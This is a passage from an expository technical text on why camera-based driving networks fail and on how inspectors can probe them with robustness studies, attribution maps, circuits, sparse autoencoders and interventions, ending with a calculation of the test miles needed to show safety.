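Two further observations suggest that the networks had memorised streets. With the original division, one network drew a side road that was not visible in any of its images. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives, its nuScenes score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on new streets.

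The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about design changed. An extra depth loss had seemed to help MapTRv2 but brought no significant gain on new streets in nuScenes. The original split is fairer for detecting vehicles and pedestrians, because they move between recordings. But UniAD's lane scores also come from nuScenes, so the same overlap in streets may have inflated them.

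### Objects in the wrong surroundings

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of a COCO photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. A leading detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. At some positions, objects that the elephant did not touch, such as a cup and a book, also disappeared from the output.

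To measure how often a pasted object changes the detection of other objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. At 20.6 per cent of positions, the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5. In most of these cases the pasted object covered part of another object, which would justify a change in the box. When they counted only positions where it covered nothing, the figure was 4.5 per cent.

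Another experiment examined which pixels led a detector to label a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label did not change when the researchers blacked out everything outside the bounding box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the background inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The classification therefore depended on pixels that did not belong to the animal.

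It is harder to say how much of this comes from learned context. An elephant next to a bookshelf is rare in COCO, but the effects also appeared when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph. They suggest several other causes, including the unnaturally sharp edges of a pasted object and chain reactions in non-maximum suppression. The experiment shows that detectors are fragile when a scene is put together in an unfamiliar way, but it can't separate the effect of the unusual scene from that of the unnatural edges.

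### Weather, darkness and noise

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, degraded test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. None of these changes appeared in the training images. On average, Faster R-CNN kept 60 per cent of its normal score on PASCAL VOC, 50 per cent on COCO and 33 per cent on Cityscapes, where many objects are small.

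Human judgement is a poor guide to which image changes harm detection. The detectors performed better in fog, which alters almost every pixel but leaves local structure intact, than with a type of noise that alters only a few pixels. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of damage did not help with other kinds.

As an indirect remedy, Michaelis and colleagues repainted each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This changes textures but leaves the objects in place, so the existing labels still fit. The last two columns come from BDD100K, where the detector was trained only on daytime images.

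| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, degraded | Cityscapes, densest fog | BDD100K, day | BDD100K, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Repainted only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Adding the repainted copies to the training set barely reduced performance on clean images and recovered a good part of the performance lost in fog, which was simulated but realistic. It helped much less at night. Real rain barely lowered the score (27.6, compared with 27.8 in clear weather), but many of the pictures labelled "rainy" showed only wet roads.

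Some of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliar images, which better training can fix, and some from missing information, since no training can restore a pedestrian whom snow has completely hidden. Michaelis and colleagues did not train a detector on night pictures for comparison, so their results do not show how much of the drop from 30.0 to 21.5 was avoidable. The fog result shows that a large part of the loss in fog was avoidable.

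### Children, adults and skin tone

Average scores can also hide differences between groups of people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They added labels for age and gender by hand and used existing labels for skin tone. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall who were hardly hidden. In the revised version of 2024, the detectors missed these shares of each group on average:

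| Comparison | Share missed | Share missed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 |
| Women and men | 21.5% | 20.3% | 1.2 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 30.2% | 29.7% | 0.4 |

Overall, only the difference by age was statistically significant. At night, the detectors missed 63 per cent of children and 38 per cent of adults, and their miss rates for women and men differed by a statistically significant 3.4 percentage points.

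Children made up only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label. Together, the detectors missed 24.3 per cent of everyone, 0.6 points more than their miss rate for adults. A buyer who looked only at the overall figure would not notice that the detectors missed nearly half the children.

An earlier version of the study found a larger gap by skin tone, with detection 7.52 per cent better for people with light skin. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Driverless car, less attentive to minority groups* reported that figure, but the revised version no longer supports it. The small average gap in the revised version combines opposite results. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points, while none of the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed a significant difference.

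Li and colleagues suggest that detectors may miss a larger share of children than of adults because children have smaller boxes, and detectors generally miss small objects. A shortage of children in the training sets could also explain the gap, but the study doesn't establish this because Li and colleagues didn't retrain any detectors. They did repeat the comparison with fewer adults, but they removed these adults from the test images, which would hardly change the rates whatever the cause. Comparing children and adults whose boxes are equally tall would test the size explanation, and adding children to the training set would test the training explanation. If size is the main cause, a sharper camera may help more than new data.

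### Texture or shape?

The best-known claim about what training images teach a network is that ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, teaches classifiers to rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used a computer program to combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, while people mostly go by shape. The same type of network relied on shape instead when it was trained on a repainted version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicted the class. Michaelis and colleagues based their remedy for bad weather on this result.

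Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the experiment. The elephant skin also covered the background, so texture took up far more of the picture than shape did, and the skin carried colours and bits of outline too. The people tested answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have led them to think of shapes. A network's preference when shape and texture conflict also does not necessarily show which cue it depends on in ordinary pictures.

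In the new study, the researchers therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered pictures. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. Nine large tiles break up the overall outline, and 36 small ones also break up parts such as a wheel or an ear. The researchers reduced texture by smoothing the surface, and they removed colour in a separate test.

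| Viewer | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. Their criticism of the older test is convincing, but this conclusion is less secure than the table suggests. By their own measurements, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only 18 per cent of the shape, so the test does not compare the two cues fairly. Comparisons within a column are safer because every viewer faced the same change.

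Those comparisons support the view, shared by both studies, that training can change the cues a network uses without any change to its architecture. Modern training, with more augmentation and longer runs, more than doubled what the ResNet-50 retained with 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of images. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A finding about photographs of cats therefore can't be assumed to apply to street scenes, and neither study tested a driving network.

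### What the training set leaves open

Two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so the training set does not fully determine behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks with equally good test scores could behave differently in other conditions even when their training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training images.

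When several cues predict the label equally well, networks trained on the same data can learn to rely on different ones. Suppose every car in a training set has both visible wheels and a dark shadow beneath it. Depending on the random initialisation, one network may learn to detect cars by their wheels and another by their shadows. Both find every car in a test set from the same streets, so the loss and test score do not distinguish them. But the second network misses cars on evenly lit days without shadows.

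An inspector should therefore not assume that test results for one training run apply to the next, even if the manufacturer changed nothing else. Training several networks with different seeds and comparing them on unusual images would show how much of their behaviour the training data do not determine, but it would multiply the computation needed for training.

Architecture also matters. With the same COCO training images, Faster R-CNN kept 50.2 per cent of its score on degraded pictures with one backbone and 56.6 per cent with a larger one. In the shuffling test with 36 tiles, EfficientNet did even worse than the basic ResNet-50. Some failures have nothing to do with the data. For example, the original YOLO cannot report three people whose centres lie in the same grid cell.

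Still, the data often matter more than the architecture. In Liu and He's test, five architectures from different periods identified which of the three collections an image came from with 77.8 to 84.7 per cent accuracy, so all of them picked up the same kind of bias. The depth networks that relied on vertical position also differed in design, but all had learned from similar street scenes. This suggests that the training set limits which behaviours are likely, while the architecture, the training recipe and chance determine which of them appear.

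### Has pretraining on web images reduced the dependence?

Many current networks start from a backbone or a complete model already trained on millions or billions of web images. If the variety of those images were enough, the small dataset used for the final training would matter much less.

Roboflow100-VL (RF100-VL), on which Robinson and colleagues compared detectors, can be used to test this. Its collections range from X-rays and aerial pictures to volleyball matches. Robicheaux and colleagues chose subjects that are rare on the web. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, scored highest among the models tested without training on the new images.

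| Detector | Training on the new images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | none | 15.7 |
| GroundingDINO | 10 examples per class | 33.3 |
| YOLOv8, medium | 10 examples per class | 21.1 |
| YOLOv8, medium | full training set | 56.4 |

Without extra training, GroundingDINO scored 49.2 on another set of 13 collections with more ordinary subjects, but 2.1 on the medical images in the new benchmark. Pretraining therefore works well for things that are common on the web, such as cars and pedestrians, and much less well for other things.

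With ten examples per class, GroundingDINO outperforms YOLO. Robicheaux and colleagues credit its large-scale pretraining, although the two detectors also differ in design. In a contest on 20 of the collections, the winning team raised the ten-example score from 33.3 to 50.1. Pretraining thus greatly reduces the number of labelled images a new task needs. All these results date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may well do better without any examples. But SAM 3, released later that year, still scored far lower on Cityscapes than a much older network trained on that dataset.

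The shuffling tests are more encouraging. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people on both of them and on smoothed pictures. On grey pictures, only EfficientNet came closer, and only slightly. But large web collections have biases of their own. Liu and He pretrained a network on several of them without labels showing which collection each image came from, then froze its weights and added a single layer to identify the collection. The network was right 78 per cent of the time, so pretraining on the mixture had not removed the differences between collections. Geographical shift also remains an active research problem. *WildIng* (2026) tests a model designed for it on Beery's camera-trap pictures and on pictures from the African savanna.

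Pretraining adds a second training set that someone investigating a failure has to examine. A carmaker can search its own recordings for children at dusk and count them. The pretraining collection may hold a billion images, as DataComp does, with no labels for age, lighting or camera height. Often, the company that trained the model has not published the collection.

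## Looking inside a trained network

Suppose a carmaker gives an inspector the code, every weight and every activation (the values the network computes for a particular image). One layer with 64 feature maps at the resolution of Bertha's cameras produces about 28.8 million activations per frame. The inspector can look up feature map 37 at the spot where the woman steps out from behind the van and find the value 4.2, but has no record of what feature map 37 is for. Somebody has to work that out afterwards, and the feature map may have no meaning that can be put into words.

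With full access to a network, an inspector can rerun the same frame with one activation changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a human driver. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition by which an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed it, and why did two similar cases turn out differently? The paper also warns that an explanation produced after training may be persuasive without being faithful to what the network computed.

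### Which pixels mattered?

An attribution map is an image marking the pixels said to have influenced an output, usually shown as a heat map over the photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the best-known method for convolutional networks. It combines the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, giving each a weight that depends on how strongly it affects the score $y$ of the class in question:

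$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map, so $\alpha_k$ is an average gradient, and $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the heat map at position $(i,j)$. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for "pedestrian". Where the woman stands, their values are 4 and 2, which gives 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. On the van, their values are 0 and 3, which gives −0.9. The formula replaces this negative value with zero, so the heat map is bright on the woman and dark on the van.

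In a user study, such maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But the maps are coarse. One cell can cover 32 × 32 pixels, which is larger than a distant pedestrian. Averaging the gradients can also remove a feature map from the result. If raising the feature map's values on the left of the image would increase the pedestrian score, and raising them on the right would reduce it by the same amount, the average gradient is zero.

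Grad-CAM explains one score, whereas a detector outputs many boxes, each with a position as well as a class. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed D-RISE for this case in 2020. The program selects one box to explain, covers random parts of the image, reruns the detector and measures how well the box survived:

$$s = \max_j \ \text{IoU}(b, b_j)\cdot \cos(p, p_j)\cdot o_j .$$

The chosen box $b$ has class probabilities $p$. The detector's $j$-th output on the partly covered image has box $b_j$, class probabilities $p_j$ and, in detectors that provide one, a confidence $o_j$ that any object is there. The cosine between $p$ and $p_j$ is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. If covering a pedestrian's legs leaves a box with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and a confidence of 1, $s$ is their product, 0.72. If covering the head leaves a box with an IoU of 0.5, a cosine of 0.4 and a confidence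 of 1, $s$ is 0.20. The program adds up thousands of masks, each weighted by its $s$, so the head becomes bright because its pixels were usually visible when the detector still found the box.

D-RISE needs no access to the weights, and an engineer can also use it on a pedestrian the detector missed by specifying the box that should have appeared. It is slow, since even the original YOLO would need almost two minutes to process 5,000 masked copies of an image. More seriously, partly covered images look unlike anything in the training set. In the experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, blacking out different areas around a cat changed its label from zebra to cat, so a D-RISE map may partly show the detector's reaction to the masks.

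People tend to accept a heat map that highlights the object they would have looked at themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues therefore introduced a test that does not depend on how the map looks. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that explains the network's behaviour should change if researchers replace those weights with random numbers. For a function as simple as $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient with respect to the inputs is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights necessarily changes the explanation. The researchers randomised whole networks layer by layer, and also randomised single layers, and compared the maps before and after.

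Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test in which the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods failed: guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM's coarse map. Their pictures barely changed when the weights were randomized. They looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces a pedestrian's outline whether or not the network uses it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that such a picture can look coherent while having nothing to do with the decision.

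Later work confirmed part of this and disputed part. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. On an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, a random network and a trained one may both respond most to that object. The paper instead used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained network and produced a clearly different map for a random one, so it passed the check.

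Passing the randomisation test is a low requirement, because a heat map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what they do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to object detectors. An inspector can use the test to reject heat maps, but not to validate them. If a carmaker's heat maps for its own street images stay much the same after the weights are randomised, the carmaker should not present them as evidence.

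Even a faithful map shows only where the influential pixels are. If the map has a bright patch at the bottom of a car, the network may have used the tyres, the shadow or the height of the patch in the image. Van Dijk and de Croon could separate these cues only by making test images.

### Single units and circuits

A different approach is to identify what each feature map responds to. Researchers call one such map, or the filter that produces it, a unit. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling of units, using a collection of images in which people had outlined more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the program marks the 0.5 per cent of positions with the highest activation across the collection and computes their IoU with each concept over all the images. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, the unit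 counts as a detector of that concept.

That limit is lenient. A unit might mark 1,000 pixels, 100 of them on cars, in images that contain 1,500 car pixels. Its score would be 100 / 2,400 = 0.042, so it would count as a car detector even though nine tenths of the pixels it marks lie elsewhere. The program also can't find a concept missing from its list, such as the shadow under a car if nobody outlined shadows. And a match shows that a concept correlates with the unit's activity, but doesn't show that later layers use that activity.

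Bau and colleagues replaced the units of a trained layer with random rotations of them. These mixtures contain the same information and allow equally good classification, but far fewer of them matched a concept than the original units did. Training tends to line up single units with things people have names for more often than chance would, even though a loss on the final output does not force inner values to have separate meanings.

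Researchers can sometimes read how one unit is built from others. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. One of its units responds to cars, and its inputs from the layer below include detectors of windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window detector are positive in the upper part of the filter and negative in the lower part, and those from the wheel detector are the reverse. The car unit is therefore most active where windows appear above wheels. Such a group of connected units is called a circuit. This one provides the kind of explanation that Creel's functional transparency requires, and it predicts that a car on its roof will produce a weaker response.

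Few circuits are so tidy. In the next layer of the same network, the connections from the car unit spread over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer that has to represent more things than it has units stores each as a combination of several units. This works as long as the things seldom appear together. Someone who labelled one of those dog units simply "dog" would miss its part in detecting cars.

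Labelling units by hand often depends on feature visualisation, which starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The result may show something like a fur texture or a row of wheels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built extra circuits into networks so that a unit's visualisation showed any picture they chose, while the network's behaviour on natural photographs stayed the same. A dishonest supplier could do this to pass an inspection. The researchers also found that in networks nobody had tampered with, visualisations activated largely different paths from natural images of the same class. A visualisation may therefore be a poor guide to how a unit responds to real road scenes.

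In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no sign that better networks are easier to understand. Their participants saw pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Natural photographs helped them more than synthetic visualisations did. Across nine networks of different size and design, people did no better with the larger or more accurate ones, and none was easier to interpret than the old GoogLeNet. The clear car circuit thus comes from a network that is unusually easy to interpret by today's standards.

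### Sparse autoencoders in driving networks

If superposition mixes several concepts in one unit, a second network might separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$, converts it into a longer list $z$ in which only a few entries may differ from zero, and tries to reconstruct $x$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 .$$

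TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder and leaves the original network unchanged. The entries of $z$ are called features.

Suppose a layer has two values and stores "car" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "wheel" as (0.7, 0.7). The activation (2.1, 2.1) could mean a car and a dog, each with a strength of 2.1, or a wheel with a strength of 3. An autoencoder that may use only one feature has to represent this as a wheel. That is usually the better guess, because few photographs show a car and a dog with equal strength. But the method assumes that a good explanation uses few features, so it will give a short explanation even when the true one is long.

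Sparse autoencoders became popular for studying language models, and researchers have since applied them to vision. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that a useful explanation must be human-readable, be testable by experiment and allow precise changes to the network's behaviour. In 2026 two teams applied sparse autoencoders to path-planning networks.

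In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS, which rates a list of candidate paths with separate heads for collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. They placed an autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, just before these heads. To label a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most. They then replaced the feature's value with its average over all scenes and measured how much each head's score changed.

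Several features responded to a vehicle ahead, and one of them affected both the collision score and the traffic-light score. A car stopped close in front often coincides with a red light, so the network had apparently learned to use the car as a cue for the light. This is a shortcut, like recognising a cow by the grass around it, and an inspector can test for it by placing a stopped car under a green light. In a second network, iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features at all, although anyone reading the car's specification would have assumed that the camera was in use.

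Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to repair GTRS by setting to zero three features that had shown a harmful or broad influence on the scores. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall driving score, where 1 is the maximum, from the original network's 0.524 to 0.496, and the repair raised it to 0.593. The score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, which means the car drove more cautiously. They identify the main feature by its negative influence on several heads but do not say what it represents, so the repair explains little about why the original network left the road.

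Attribution maps for single features can be hard to interpret. A feature may stand for lighting or weather, which has no location, or it may mark everything except the object it concerns. In GTRS, the strides of the convolutional layers also produced a bright patch in the middle of the image that could hide the real signal.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of evidence that are seldom measured on the same features. Their planner chooses among 50 possible paths using one front camera, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The team used an image-editing model to change green lights to red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs the same. In one example, a red light changed the plan from driving on to stopping, and a handful of features also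 changed greatly. The team then increased single features directly, without editing the images.

A feature that means "reason to stop" should rise when a pedestrian appears, and raising it by hand should make the car brake. The two effects agreed in direction in 61 per cent of cases, against about 50 per cent by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the picture accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues correctly describe the alignment as consistently positive, but it is so weak that an inspector who labelled features by the images that activate them would often be wrong about what they do to the car.

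Another of their results is weaker than it sounds. The planner receives an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight, so it is no surprise that the instruction can be recovered from inside the network. Groups of features that were active together revealed it with 98.3 per cent accuracy, though the groups were formed without using it. The image played a part in about a third of the variation in the features, and the instruction and past movement alone accounted for the rest.

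Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a feature is understandable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a score from language research. A model writes a caption for each patch of an image. A language model receives the captions and a feature's activations for five images and proposes a description of what the feature represents. A language model then predicts the feature's activations on new images from only that description and the new captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The team checked this score in a user study and compared it with the usual measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features it uses. The usual measures did not agree with the new score or with one another. A supplier could therefore report an excellent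 reconstruction for features that nobody understands. The tests used pictures of birds and other single objects, and street scenes are unlikely to be easier.

### Does the planner use the box?

A jointly trained driving system may display a correct box around every cyclist for its passengers. The boxes show that the shared feature maps contain enough information to locate the cyclists, but not that the planner used it. In some designs, the boxes themselves cannot affect the planned path. In *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), the heads for road users, lanes and occupied ground all take the same bird's-eye-view map as input. The planner is another head on that map and receives nothing from the others. Engineers can therefore switch off the other heads while the car is driving without changing the planned path, and doing so helps make the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

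An inspector can find out what the planner uses by changing one value, keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the plan changes. If the value is supposed to represent a van 20 metres ahead, changing it to what it would be for a van at 10 metres should make the car brake earlier. If the plan stays the same, the planner was not relying on that value.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, changed the inputs to VAD, a network similar to UniAD whose planner also receives the car's speed and acceleration. They tested it on recorded drives from nuScenes. The detection score runs from 0 to 100, and the path error is again measured against the human driver's path.

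| Change to the input | Detection score | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Simulated rain in all images | 29.1 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| All images blank | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Speed reported as half the true value | 45.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 |
| Speed reported as zero | 45.5 | 6.16 | 7.98 |

When given blank images, the network found no objects, yet its planned path was only 9 centimetres worse on average. A false speed made the plan useless, even though the network's boxes around objects were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues explain that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the recordings, so continuing at the same speed is usually right.

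The table's rows with damaged images are better evidence than those with false speeds, because even a careful planner would fail if given a false speed. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the planner is told 5, it will place the car 15 metres too far back after three seconds, however well it interprets the images. Even the rows with damaged images do not show that the cameras were useless. With blank images, collisions rose by more than half, and the share of paths that hit the edge of the road rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent. The planner used the images somewhat, but in situations too rare to affect the average much.

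An intervention can also test a suspicion raised by an attribution map. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) displayed the attention weights of a planner in a driving simulator. The planner attended strongly to isolated spots far from the car, often hidden behind other objects. Like any attribution map, this picture proves little by itself. Holtz and colleagues therefore blocked the planner's view of the outer fifth of the bird's-eye-view map on each side, without retraining. The driving score rose from 66.9 to 71.8 out of 100, and the share of completed routes from 36 to 41 per cent. The planner had been using those regions, and this had made it drive worse.

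The researchers suspect the network had memorised landmarks along the training routes. Training a new network whose planner had to work from a compressed version of the map raised the driving score further, to 82.6. The path error on recorded drives hardly changed throughout, so the problem would not have shown up without a simulator. The mask suits the simulator's towns but might hide a side street elsewhere.

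Interventions can also give misleading results. Changing an activation may produce a combination of values that never occurs on any road, and the resulting plan reveals little about normal driving. A more common problem is that the same information reaches the planner by several paths. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that leaving out the explicit inputs for the map, stop signs or obstacles made no significant difference to a planner, while leaving out the bird's-eye-view features greatly harmed its performance. It is much more likely that the bird's-eye-view features also contain the obstacles than that obstacles do not matter to this planner. To show that a planner ignores a pedestrian, an inspector has to remove her from every path by which information about her could arrive.

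### Readable bottlenecks and their price

An engineer can ensure that the planner uses the boxes by giving it no other input. In 2020, Koh and colleagues called networks of this kind concept bottleneck models. Their networks first predict readable properties, such as a bird's wing colour or bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then compute the answer from these properties alone. If a doctor corrects a wrong property, the network updates its answer. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the knee X-rays and slightly less accurate on the birds.

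In driving, using readable outputs appears to reduce performance more. Weng and colleagues removed their planner's access to the bird's-eye-view map and gave it the output of one other part, either in readable form or as the learned queries from which that part computes its output. With the complete map, the collision rate was 0.13 per cent and the path error was 0.53 metres.

| The planner receives only | Readable form: collisions (%) | Readable form: error (m) | Learned queries: collisions (%) | Learned queries: error (m) |
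|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Lanes and road edges | 1.22 | 1.59 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Occupied ground | 1.85 | 3.26 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Replacing queries with boxes multiplied the collision rate by seven, but the figures probably overstate the harm. A planner that receives only boxes or only lanes lacks the information in the other, while the learned queries can contain some of both because attention gathers it from the full map. Weng and colleagues did not run the fairer test of giving the planner boxes, lanes and occupied ground together, as the older modular systems did. All the figures also come from tests on recorded drives, which have the weaknesses that the blank images exposed.

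Readable heads are useful to the planner even when it never receives their output. In a version whose planner used only the shared map, the collision rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent when Weng and colleagues left the head for occupied ground out of training. Not all designers keep these heads. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a network trained without perception tasks, which saves the cost of labels but leaves no boxes to inspect.

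A bottleneck can also be less readable than it looks. If it passes on probabilities, training can encode extra information in their decimals. A pedestrian probability of 0.91 might come to mean "standing" and 0.93 "about to walk", and the planner would use a distinction that no engineer knows about. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated such leakage in concept models in 2021. Rounding each probability to yes or no prevents most of it, but lowers accuracy somewhat further and again discards the pedestrian with a score of 0.45.

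Some designers build the sparse layer into the network from the start. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) does this in a convolutional network that analyses galaxy images, and argues that a two-layer autoencoder fitted after training is too simple to disentangle a deep network accurately. The predictions must pass through the sparse features, so there is no doubt that the network uses them, though people still have to work out what each feature means.

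### Explain opaque networks or replace them?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, citing among other examples a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial program used in American courts.

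The example using age and earlier offences does not carry over directly to cameras, because a single pixel, unlike those variables, has no meaning by itself. Rudin and several colleagues therefore designed ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures and shows the user which ones it matched. They reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. But a learned convolutional backbone still determines what counts as similar, so the model remains partly opaque, though less so than an ordinary network. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression people hardly notice could change the matches.

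Rudin's position is more convincing for the steps after perception, and UniAD provides a documented case. Li and colleagues found that UniAD's hand-written last step, which moves the planned path away from occupied ground, lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the share of paths that hit the road's edge from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. This happened because the formula has a penalty for occupied cells but none for leaving the road. An engineer can add the missing term in an afternoon, whereas a learned planner with the same fault would need retraining, and nobody could be sure beforehand that this would help. Being able to read the formula made the fault easy to explain and repair, but the formula had been public for about a year before a new measurement revealed the problem.

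The missing refrigerator is still the best case in vision for the opposite position. Van Dijk and de Croon did not understand Monodepth as a whole, but they could predict which obstacles it would overlook because they knew it relied on the dark edge beneath objects. Researchers also found the unused rear camera and the harmful edges of the bird's-eye-view map in networks that nobody could fully explain. An inspector who had waited for an equally accurate interpretable detector would have found none of these faults.

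Since no such detector exists for street scenes, refusing to study opaque ones would mean driving with them unexamined. Rudin's objection does limit what the studies can establish. Researchers found each of these faults by changing something and seeing the output change, or stay the same when it should have changed. A pedestrian detector that responds correctly to ten such changes may still use a cue that nobody thought to change.

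## Testing a network and proving properties of it

An inspector can test a pedestrian detector, and prove some of its properties, without understanding its weights. Changing an image and watching the output can reveal a fault, but it does not show how often the detector fails. The inspector can find that out by counting failures on the road or in prepared tests. A mathematical proof can rule out failures for some very small changes to an image.

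### How many miles without a death?

In 2013, road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by driving alone that its cars do no worse. If every mile carries the same probability $p$ of a death, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

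$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

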